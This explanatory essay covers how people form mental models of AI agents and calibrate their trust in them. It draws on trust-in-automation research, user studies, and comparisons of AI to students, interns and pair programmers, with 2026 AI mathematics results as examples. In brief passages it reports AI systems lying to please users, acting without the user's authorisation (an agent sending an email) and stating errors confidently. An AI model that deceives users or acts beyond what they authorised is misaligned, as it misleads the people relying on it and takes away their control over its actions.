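# Mental models of AI capability and how people use them to decide when to trust an agent's output

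## Mental models, capability profiles and calibrated trust

A mental model is a person's simplified picture of how something behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. People have mental models of their cars and colleagues, and many now form them of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as files, code and the web. Agents produce more work than their users can check, so users rely on their mental models to decide which parts to use without checking.

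Suppose a city official asks an agent how fifty other cities regulate short-term rentals. Forty minutes later the agent returns a sixty-page report with a table of fifty rows and two hundred references. The official has one afternoon to review it, which is enough time to read the summary, skim the table and open a dozen of the references. To judge the rest, she can use the advice of a colleague who uses the same agent and told her to treat it like a good second-year graduate student. She has a fair idea of what such a student gets right.

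The colleague's advice is a comparison, a mental model that a person borrows from something familiar, such as a student, an intern or a tool. Experimenters often call it a metaphor. She would rather have the agent's capability profile, which gives a system's level of performance for each task or ability instead of a single average score. The profile might show that this agent copies fees out of city ordinances almost without error but often fails to notice that a city has repealed the ordinance. People have uneven profiles too, but an AI system's strengths and weaknesses fall in different places, which is what researchers mean by its jaggedness. For any one row of the table, what matters is local reliability, the probability that the output is right on that particular task. This can differ greatly from the average over many tasks.

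### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary for the official's decision predates AI agents and comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. For an agent's user, trust is the belief that the output will be good, and reliance is the act of using it. The two often don't match. An operator may trust a controller but leave it off because switching it on takes too much effort, and an official with a deadline may use a table that she only half believes.

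Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust below it distrust, which leads to disuse. For AI systems, the resulting behaviour is usually called over-reliance or under-reliance. Their examples of over-reliance are pilots who failed to take over from an autopilot as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. An example of under-reliance is the operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers, which lost the mills part of the benefit of automation.

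Suppose that checking an output takes 10 minutes and that fixing an error that slips through takes an hour. Suppose also that the check's detection rate (the share of an agent's errors that a given check by a given person catches) is 100%. The expected repair time for an unchecked output is then 60 minutes times the probability that it is wrong, so checking saves time on average whenever that probability is above one in six.

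| | Expects 90% right, when 60% are | Expects 60% right, when 90% are |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the user expects from accepting one output | 6 minutes | 24 minutes |
| What the user therefore does | Accepts all 100 | Checks all 100 |
| What that costs in fact | 40 errors: 2,400 minutes | 100 checks: 1,000 minutes |
| What the opposite choice would have cost | 1,000 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Loss from the wrong belief | 1,400 minutes | 400 minutes |

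Both users reason correctly from what they believe, so their losses come entirely from their mistaken beliefs. The trusting user loses more only because of the figures used here. If checks took longer or errors did less harm, the distrustful user could lose more. The distrustful user might also decide not to use the agent at all, and would then miss out on 90 good outputs. Some miscalibration is harmless because it doesn't change what the user does. For example, a user who expects 75% of outputs to be right when only 60% are will still check everything, as she should.

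Calibrated trust in the full sense matches an agent's reliability in each situation, as well as its average reliability. Lee and See add two properties of trust that describe this. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions of a system, and to its state at a particular moment, rather than to the system as a whole. Suppose the agent is right on 90% of the 100 outputs overall, but 80 of them are easy for it (98% right) and 20 are hard (58% right). A user who trusts every output at 90% is perfectly calibrated on average. She accepts them all and loses 600 minutes to 10 errors. A user who knows which 20 are hard spends 200 minutes checking those and loses an average of 96 minutes to the 1.6 errors expected among the rest, for a total of 296 minutes.

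Users tend to mix trust with reliance when they describe their own trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false statements in chatbot output. One respondent reported trusting the information 100% when a mistake would be acceptable, and 70 to 80% when it had to be correct. Higher stakes raise the reliability a reader needs before using an answer, so it is sensible to adjust for them, but they don't change how likely the answer is to be right. About 11% of respondents described adjusting to the stakes in this way.

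### What a mental model of an AI system contains

*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020) identifies three components of a person's mental model of an AI agent, based on a word-guessing game. An AI program named WordBot gave one-word hints, and a human player tried to guess the target word. The researchers derived the components from how the program actually played and what players said aloud during the game.

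Global behaviour is how the system acts in general. WordBot carried nothing over from earlier rounds and rarely changed its approach after a wrong guess. Knowledge distribution is how the system's knowledge varies by topic. 35% of WordBot's hints were bad when the target was a place, compared with 11% when it was related to food. Local behaviour is what the system does in a single case. For example, WordBot gave an antonym as its hint in 11% of cases, which confused players who expected synonyms.

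For the official's agent, global behaviour would include whether it asks about an ambiguous request or picks an interpretation and continues. Its knowledge distribution might be strong for large cities and weak for small towns. Local behaviour is what it put in the row for the one city whose website was down. A capability profile is close to a knowledge distribution, but it also covers what a system can do.

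A description of how the system works may not provide all this. In Gero and colleagues' study, WordBot had access to a database that listed the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre under Paris, but its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such explanations with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. One group watched a video on how to use an assistant (which gives a functional mental model), and the other watched a video that also explained how it works (a structural one). Everyone then wrote a cover letter with the assistant, after the researchers had inserted spelling and grammar mistakes into its suggestions. The structural group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as a possible cause.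 The result needs a second experiment because the difference was in the opposite direction in their eight-person pilot, where faulty suggestions made up 11% of those the structural group accepted and 22% of those the functional group accepted.

Experience does not automatically give people an accurate mental model either. In an online version of the word game with 89 players, Gero and colleagues found no difference in mental models between those who played five rounds and those who played ten. Players who won more often had more accurate models; in particular, they were less inclined to think that WordBot remembered earlier games. These results are hard to interpret because ten rounds is not much experience, and the less successful players gave higher ratings on every question about WordBot, so some of the gap may come from a general tendency to rate the program generously.

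In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had people estimate the quiz scores of AI systems and of other people. They also summarise other research that bears on the three components. People guess what an AI system knows from what they know themselves, and they start from their own abilities when they predict how it will handle a single case. They can learn a system's overall behaviour, but they understand it less well as the pattern of its errors becomes more complicated and more random, and first impressions bias their understanding. Kelly and colleagues argue that an accurate mental model matters in practice because a system can match or beat a person overall and still have blind spots, and someone who knows where these are is better placed to decide when to take its advice.

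### From comparison to revision

A mental model does its work in a sequence, and each step can go wrong separately.

The official has hardly used the agent, so her first picture of it comes from a colleague's comparison. Lee and See note that reputation and gossip also set the initial level of trust in people, and that a role alone can create trust. For example, people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the title. Comparing an agent to someone in a trusted role gives it some of that trust, even if no similar safeguards apply to the agent.

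The official then predicts how the agent will do on the task at hand. She reasons that a good second-year student would copy fees and permit rules correctly but be less reliable on how strictly each city enforces them, and she expects the same of the agent. This turns her general picture of the agent into an estimate of its local reliability, and that estimate can be wrong even if the comparison is fair overall.

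Then she reads some or all of the output. The table is tidy, the references look right, and a note lists three cities for which the agent found nothing. These signals raise or lower her estimate of the output, whether or not they are good evidence of its quality. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes users who followed an agent's work in a spreadsheet step by step. They reported trusting the output more because they had been present while the agent built it, not because it was more accurate. Users who checked more carefully also trusted it more, which is reasonable if their checks kept finding the output correct. But trust that rises simply from watching has not become better calibrated.

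After that she decides whether to accept, check or reject each part. She accepts most of the table, checks the twelve rows the council will ask about, and rejects the section on enforcement.

The last step is revision. Two of the twelve rows are wrong, and both cite an ordinance that the city has since repealed. She could lower her trust in the agent across the board. She could instead revise its capability profile, concluding that it reports the text of a rule well but is poor at noticing whether the rule is still in force, which would at least help her choose which of the other 38 rows to check next. Or she could question the comparison with a student, if she thinks a student would have seen the repeal notice at the top of the page. She will start the next task from whichever conclusion she chooses.

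### Why agents raise the stakes

The same misjudgments do more harm with agents than with a chatbot that answers one question, partly because errors accumulate across steps. If a task takes 20 steps, each step has a 98% chance of being right, and all of them must be right, the whole task succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98^20). A user whose mental model comes from single answers will expect something near 98%. The real figure may well be higher than 67%, because agents catch some of their own errors, for example by running tests on their code, and because not every error spoils the result. But users see the finished output and seldom see the step that went wrong.

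*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied 20 computer science students using OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. Their trust varied by task and was lowest, at 3.10 on a five-point scale, when the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. For that task, their wish to approve the action beforehand reached 4.65. Checking which file to hand in for a grade had higher stakes but did not provoke the same reaction, apparently because the students could verify the answer before anything happened. Some students regretted delegating even when they rated the result a success, because the agent had done something they would not have authorised. With 20 students and one email task, the study cannot separate the effect of an action being irreversible from that of its being visible to others. It does suggest that people using agents have to consider whether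 the system should have acted at all, a question that a wrong answer in a chat window never raises.

The volume of agent output is also a problem, and software developers have met it first. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that code review used to work because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs for a paragraph. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes the effect on Apache DataFusion, an open-source project where the queue of proposed code changes grew from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account submitted twelve in under three hours. Lamb used to take the effort behind a proposal as evidence of its author's commitment, but can no longer do so.

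Commercial teams also report a shortage of review capacity. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which a seller of AI code review sponsored. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

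*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. It found that the share of agent-written changes that developers merged with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. But the reviews of agent-written changes are less independent. For 40.1% of these changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work, while the comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. The paper warns that some of these trends reverse depending on whether that developer is counted as a reviewer.

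Developers can no longer assume that someone reads all the code. Osmani once advised them to review every generated line, but *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) withdraws that advice. It maintains that every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but a careful human reading of each line is now only one way to provide that. The Anthropic team behind the coding agent Claude Code has the agent write about 90% of its code, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

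## Comparing AI systems to students of different levels

The advice to treat an agent like a good second-year graduate student ranks AI systems by level of education. Mathematicians, forecasters and AI companies have made similar comparisons, mostly to convey how capable a new model is. The official has a more practical purpose for hers. She wants to decide which parts of a sixty-page report she can use without checking.

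### Tao's graduate student

The best-known example comes from Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA and a Fields Medalist. In September 2024 he tried o1, a new OpenAI model that reasoned before answering, and compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He considered previous models closer to an incompetent one.

The Stack describes the tests behind the remark. Tao first asked a vaguely worded question that a person could answer by finding the right theorem in the literature and applying it. Earlier models had named some relevant concepts but invented the details, while o1 identified the theorem, Cramér's, and answered well. On a harder problem about power series, o1 reached a correct and well-written solution, but only after many hints. It did not come up with the key ideas and made some substantial mistakes.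 Tao also asked for a result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof line by line, and found o1's initial breakdown of the task sensible. He thought that models one or two generations later, combined with tools such as proof checkers, might reach the level of a competent graduate student.

Tao soon apologised for part of the remark, saying he had not meant that human students fall on a single fixed scale of competence. Contributing to an existing project is a minor part of graduate study, he wrote, and a student who is poor at it can still succeed through creativity, curiosity or clear exposition. Because students also improve over the years and an individual model does not, Tao thought a fixed measure was fair only to the model.

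In an October 2024 interview with *The Atlantic*, reprinted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), Tao also narrowed his claim about o1. He had compared it to a graduate student only as a research assistant who works through the tedious steps of a project, and even in that role it needed a lot of help. When he gave it a problem he already knew how to solve, along with a hint, it could do the routine steps but never found the clever ones. It didn't use the hint and tried something that failed. After he corrected it, it followed his instructions reasonably well until it got stuck again.

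By March 2026 Tao was much more positive. At a conference on AI in mathematics and theoretical physics, he called current models "ready for primetime" because they now save more time than they waste. This account comes from *Terence Tao* (2026), published by OpenAI, which sells the models he was praising. It also reports that Tao regards the models as assistants rather than peers, finds them unreliable in some areas, and warns that they can produce polished arguments with a hidden weak step. According to *the 2026 prediction* (2026), he had expected in 2023 that AI of the 2026 generation, properly used, would be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research, which is not quite how he described it in March.

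The March verdict is also a different kind of statement from the one in 2024, because whether a model saves time depends on which tasks the user gives it. Tao uses models for literature searches, code, plots and quick tests of whether an approach is worth pursuing. A mathematician who chose tasks badly could lose time with the same models.

### From preschool to doctorate

Three months before Tao's remark, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), which likened GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. He extrapolated from this trend to argue that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He granted that the comparison was imperfect and that GPT-4 was better than a high-school student at some tasks but unable to do others.

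Nobody has measured whether the step from preschool to elementary school is as large as the step from high school to a research job, so a straight line through these levels proves little. Still, the comparison has turned out to be a good forecast, given what AI systems did in 2026.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-3 had felt to him like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 like talking to a college student, and GPT-5 like talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Users quickly replied with counterexamples in which GPT-5 miscounted the letter b in "blueberry" and labelled maps of the United States with states that don't exist. A month later, Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, dismissed talk of "PhD intelligences" as nonsense. He agreed that the systems had some abilities at that level, but said they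 did not have them across the board and could still make mistakes in school mathematics or simple counting if someone worded the question in a certain way.

Miscounting letters is weak evidence about whether GPT-5 knew graduate-level chemistry. The critics' examples matter because people infer from the PhD label that the model can count, as they would with a colleague who has a doctorate, and so don't check.

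People also choose different levels. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a high school student and Altman to a college student, while Tao likened the models before o1 to incompetent graduate students. Any of them could be right, because they were judging different things. Altman was describing how a conversation felt, and Tao how much help he got with a research problem.

### The five claims inside a level

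People who hear that an agent works at the level of a graduate student tend to assume five separate things about it. The table compares what people commonly assume about a student on each point with what Tao reported about o1 and similar models in 2024.

| Claim | A graduate student | o1 and similar models in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows | Knows the main results of the field | Found the right theorem from a vague description |
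| How hard a task it can finish | Can finish a modest research problem | Did the routine steps but missed the key ideas |
| How much supervision it needs | Works alone between meetings | Needed repeated hints within one problem |
| What kinds of mistakes it makes | Gets stuck, or goes wrong on the hard parts | Ignored a hint, or went back to an approach that had already failed |
| How it improves | Learns from corrections over several years | Started again from nothing in each new session |

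The power-series problem shows the difference between the first claim and the third. o1 had enough knowledge to write out a correct solution, but it needed Tao's guidance to do so. Suppose a mathematician could solve such a problem alone in two hours. A student might take a week but need only one half-hour meeting, saving the mathematician an hour and a half. A model responds within a minute but goes wrong eight times, and each time the mathematician spends 15 minutes finding the error and writing a hint. That takes her two hours, so she saves no time, even if the model can recall more theorems than the student.

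More precise rankings, such as the physicist Matthew Schwartz's ranking of Claude as a second-year graduate student, still combine all five claims. The extra precision usually comes from one or two of them, and a listener cannot tell which unless the speaker describes the work behind the ranking, as Tao did.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has used this kind of comparison to set a target. In October 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company would have AI systems able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported.

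On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. The post defines a research intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition covers two of the five claims, task difficulty and the amount of supervision. It leaves out what the system knows, how it goes wrong and whether it learns.

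Part of OpenAI's evidence is that, by mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The success rates are more relevant, and they generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and OpenAI notes that more complex tasks need more steering. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

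Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade. An AI classifier also did part of the grading by judging which tasks had succeeded, and the figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. These are good reasons to treat the success rates as approximate. The intervention rate sounds high but is harder to interpret, because a human intern would also often stop to ask something during a six-hour task, and the post gives no figure for human interns. OpenAI's claim is believable under its own definition, which requires human direction. A manager who hears "intern" and expects to leave the agent alone for several days is assuming more than OpenAI claimed.

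Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He may well be right about the tasks, but companies also take on interns to train them and later hire the good ones, so an intern who gets less done over the summer than the model would can still be the better investment.

### What the comparison gets right

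People who have supervised students know to set bounded tasks, expect mistakes and look at the intermediate steps. These practices also work well with agents. Comparing an agent to a student takes only a few words, while a capability profile might run to hundreds of rows.

The official could have used this comparison better. She would have asked a new student for five of the fifty cities first and gone through them together, checking them against the ordinances, rather than waiting for the finished report. Two of the twelve rows she eventually checked were wrong. At that rate, a first batch of five would contain at least one error about 60% of the time (1 − (5/6)^5). After finding one, she could have told the agent to look for repeals before it started on the other 45.

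Leading mathematicians work with AI in a similar way. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, uses it to speed up routine work and checks its output independently, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Tao can also check the work he was handing over in March. He can run the code, look at the plot and open the papers that a literature search finds, so a mistake in any of these would do little harm.

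### How the test sets the level

In July 2025, Tao warned against treating AI capability as a single quantity that puts a task either within or beyond the reach of current tools. He wrote that capability can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and assistance a tool gets and how people report the results. His example was that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On each of two days, contestants get four and a half hours to solve three hard problems with pen and paper, and they may not talk to their teammates or team leader. A gold medal required 35 of 42 points, equivalent to perfect answers to five of the six problems.

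A small change to these rules can change the medal. Suppose a contestant has a 20% chance of solving a certain problem. If six equally good contestants work on it separately, and a team leader who can recognise a correct solution submits the best attempt, the chance of success rises to 74% (1 − 0.8^6), although no student has become better at mathematics. If the leader also keeps quiet about the problems that all six failed, the public sees only successes. A company can do the same with six runs of a model. A user who runs the model once and can't recognise a correct solution still has only a 20% chance of getting one.

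Tao later turned the warning into a template in a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which he wrote up as the essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He treats a claim about AI capability as a sentence with blanks to fill in: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Two people who fill in the blanks differently can disagree about "the level of AI" without disagreeing about any fact. Tao adds that much of the public evidence leaves important blanks empty because people announce successes and keep quiet about failures.

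He singles out the First Proof project as an exception. For its second batch, mathematicians contributed ten research-level problems that they had solved but never posted online. Four AI systems attempted them, using models available to the public in late May 2026, and experts refereed the answers. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show how well any one system did. The best system could have passed on anywhere from two to seven problems, so someone who subscribes to only one of the four needs that system's own score.

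Failures matter just as much when judging a much larger set of results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems across mathematics, which *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says became known as the "Mathpocalypse". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model tried. Leech and colleagues count three proofs that OpenAI withdrew and fourteen that it repaired within days, which they call normal for frontier mathematics.

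No living mathematician could match those 234 solutions, so a 6% success rate on such problems is extraordinary. But the rate gives little indication of what the model does when it fails, which a person relying on the model would want to know. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

### Where the scale runs out

Comparing an AI system to a student assumes that its supervisor is more capable than it is. In mathematics, this stopped being a safe assumption during 2026. In an interview published in December 2025, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said that AI helped him mainly with writing and transcription. According to *From Solvers to Research*, by August 2026 he was reporting that the best models surpassed him on some tasks. That same month, Anthropic's model Claude worked for eleven days to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem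 into Lean. Anthropic reports that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that on 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In August, an internal version of Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, but only improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said then that it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The hypothesis was proved in November using a different approach.

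Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. He had been preparing for the problem since his student days. He says he supplied the early strategy, which was an analogy with a much simpler setting, and steered the work towards the right version of the full problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He had little mastery of one of the areas of mathematics the proof uses, and he released the complete argument before he understood all of it.

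The system in this account does not match any level of education. It used mathematics that its supervisor did not know to complete a task that no one had managed to finish in 167 years, but it needed him to set the direction. By contrast, OpenAI says that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of its October results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The system's writing was also worse than a student's. Alpöge had Claude generate a prose version that exceeded 250,000 pages, which he called slop and chose not to post. Its first theorem began by explaining that a number different from one half is either greater or less than one half. Alpöge had also used Claude to obtain an earlier result on six-dimensional spheres. Quanta Magazine reports that Mohammed Abouzaid, an expert in the field at Stanford, found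 that paper, which was nearly 100 pages long, extremely poorly written.

This gap matters because a doctorate also certifies that its holder can explain and defend the work. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, claiming that an argument must give people insight to count as a proof. Most of the dispute disappears if correctness is separated from understanding, since the theorem is proved and people are still coming to understand it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how well people had digested them and put this one last. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Within five days of the announcement, researchers at Anthropic had cut the Lean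 proof from about 17 million lines to 76,000, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since written guides to the argument.

Mathematicians could accept the proof without deciding what level Claude is at, because Lean checks every step, whoever or whatever wrote it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. That is a tiny fraction of the work for the Riemann hypothesis, but it was a larger job for OpenAI's October release. Of the results in that release, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues wrote that, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

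The official can't do the same, because no program will certify that a city's ordinance is still in force. She also has far less experience steering AI than Alpöge, and she doesn't have the internal model he used. Alpöge has been unusually successful at getting new theorems out of AI. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not tell, in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, how much of this success came from skill and how much from better models and more computing power, but suspected that both contributed.

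## Interns, tools and experts: how the choice of comparison changes use

The official might have checked every row of the table if her colleague had told her to treat the agent like an intern, and none if the colleague had said "expert". If she had thought of it as a search engine, she would probably have looked up the fifty cities one at a time instead of asking for a report. People mostly promote these comparisons because they found them useful themselves, but researchers have only partly tested whether the choice of comparison changes what others do.

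### The intern

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, compared AI to an intern in *On-boarding your AI Intern*, a May 2023 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He argued that people get more out of AI by thinking of it as a person, although it isn't one, than by thinking of it as software. He described AI interns as "somewhat alien", extremely fast workers that "sometimes lie to make you happy". He wanted readers to learn AI's strengths and weaknesses by trying it on every part of their jobs, as a manager learns those of a new worker. He guessed that this takes at least five to ten hours. Asking the AI what it can do is no substitute, because its answer may be naive or wrong.

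Mollick also sorted tasks by how much of the work the user keeps. Users do some tasks alone, delegate some and review the results, do some jointly with the AI, and leave a few to it without checking. He expected the unchecked group to be very small in 2023, but he put some of his own work in it. He often asked AI for Python programs and used whatever code it gave him, because he doesn't know Python. Few managers would treat an intern's code that way, so Mollick did not apply his own comparison consistently.

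In November 2024 he gave up the intern comparison. He wrote in *Getting started with AI* that it makes people use AI in "very constrained ways", and that any recent leading model was probably better than any intern they would hire, but also weirder. He suggested picturing an infinitely patient new coworker who comes highly recommended, has unclear abilities and forgets everything between conversations. This describes the models of the time more accurately, but it is less useful as a comparison because it gives users less experience to draw on. People know how to handle an intern, but nobody has worked with a colleague who forgets everything overnight.

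The intern comparison has also become dated. Microsoft's *Why one expert says AI is like the world's greatest intern* argues for treating AI as a person partly because of the tasks it is good at, such as writing and art, and says it struggles with advanced mathematics. A reader who still relies on that description would now badly underestimate AI's mathematical ability.

### Junior developers and pair programmers

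Programmers often compare a coding agent to a junior developer. This comparison has no single author. It adds to the intern comparison an established routine in which a senior developer writes a clear specification, the junior writes the code, and the senior reviews it.

When he writes code for real use, Simon Willison, a programmer who co-created the web framework Django, treats the model as "a digital intern, hired to type code for me" (*Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, 2025). He decides a function's name, its inputs and the checks it must make, and the model writes the rest. Claude wrote one such function in 15 seconds, and he estimates it would have taken him most of 15 minutes.

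His favourite mental model, however, is an "over-confident pair programming assistant" that looks things up very fast and does tedious work without complaint. In pair programming, two developers work on the same code together, so each sees the other's mistakes as they happen. He stresses "over-confident" because the models make mistakes that no competent colleague would, such as calling a software library that doesn't exist. He would instantly stop trusting a person who did that, but he warns against judging a model the same way.

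The advice is sound for code, because a program that calls a nonexistent library usually fails the first time someone runs it. The mistake does little harm and is weak evidence about the rest of the program. The official has less reason to be forgiving. If the agent made up an ordinance, nothing would crash, and she would have to wonder whether it had also made up ordinances for the other 49 cities.

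Willison also varies his supervision within a single project, depending on how easily he can tell whether the result is right. One afternoon, he used the coding agent Claude Code to build a web page listing the history of his small software tools. The agent wrote two scripts, and he never read the first one. He looked at what it produced, saw that the links were cut short, and asked for a fix. That part took 17 minutes and cost 61 cents. The next step was to change how the site publishes itself, and he watched closely because he didn't know how to do it himself. The page went live, but he noticed an unexpected extra job running. The documentation he read didn't explain it, and he found the cause by following a hunch and checking the site's settings.

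### The ghost and the tool

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared AI models to ghosts, which doesn't imply a particular job. In his October 2025 post *Animals vs. Ghosts*, he wrote that AI laboratories are summoning ghosts rather than building animals. In an interview that month, quoted by Willison, he explained that evolution produces animals, while models come from "imitation of humans" and of what people have put on the internet.

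Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, also points out that an animal keeps learning throughout its life, while a model starts each time from the same fixed weights (the numbers set by training), processes some text and stops. Animals were shaped by the need to survive, whereas companies under commercial pressure train models to solve problems or win users' upvotes. An animal that fails at any one of many tasks may die, so evolution leaves few large gaps in its abilities, but nothing comparable happens to a model that can't count the letters in a word. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* adds that models become unusually strong near subjects where a computer can check the answers, because companies can train them intensively there.

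Software can easily test whether code runs, but not whether a town still enforces a rule, so on this view the official should expect the agent to be better at building the table than at judging enforcement. The ghost comparison doesn't show her how much better, and it gives her no routine to follow, because she has never supervised a ghost.

People already think of software as a tool. Willison has used a version of this comparison too, calling language models "fancy autocomplete" in the same post where he recommends the pair programmer comparison. Thinking of a model as a tool keeps responsibility with the user, since nobody blames a spreadsheet for a bad budget. But it also encourages people to ask for small, separate operations.

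Mollick describes a study of medical diagnosis in which this may have done harm. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 did no better than those who couldn't, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Many used it like a search engine, asking questions such as whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. Only a fraction realised that they could paste in the whole case history and ask for a full answer. Mollick also blames doctors' reluctance to let a machine overrule them, and we can't tell from his account how much each cause contributed. Still, doctors who never give the model the whole case lose most of its help before they have to decide whether to trust its diagnosis.

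### What each comparison predicts

The table shows what someone would predict from each comparison if they took it literally. "Intern" here means an ordinary intern, without Mollick's warnings.

| | Intern | Junior developer | Over-confident pair programmer | Ghost | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Remembers last week's instructions | Gets to know the codebase | Knows what the pair did today | Starts afresh each time | Keeps only files and settings |
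| Effort | Keen, but gets tired | Slow and steady | Fast and uncomplaining | Does what training rewarded | The same every time |
| Honesty | Usually admits being lost | Asks when stuck | Sounds sure when wrong | Repeats what people say and like | Has no motives |
| Learning | Improves over the summer | Improves through code review | Corrects course when told | Changes only with retraining | Changes only with an update |
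| Weak spots | Anything needing experience | Design and large changes | Details it didn't look up | Wherever training didn't reach | Known limits, in the manual |
| Where it misleads | Understates knowledge, overstates memory | Suggests that simple code is safe code | Assumes someone is watching each step | Says little about what to do next | Hides varied answers and plausible errors |

The memory row now depends on the product as much as on the model. Many agents save notes between sessions, which makes them more like the junior developer than they were in 2024, although a saved note is only useful if the agent reads it at the right moment. The pair programmer comparison fits less well now that agents can work longer unsupervised. In March 2025 Willison could watch a session that lasted a few minutes, but the official's agent worked alone for forty minutes, and nobody was there to object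 when it misread the first repealed ordinance.

### The same agent under different labels

All of this is advice from experienced users. Testing whether a label has any effect by itself requires changing the label while keeping the agent the same, as *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) did.

Two psychological theories lead to opposite predictions about how introducing an agent as highly competent affects its ratings. According to assimilation theory, people adjust what they perceive to fit what they expected, so the introduction should raise the ratings. Contrast theory holds that people judge the gap between what they expected and what they got. The introduction should then lower the ratings, because the agent is less likely to exceed expectations and more likely to disappoint.

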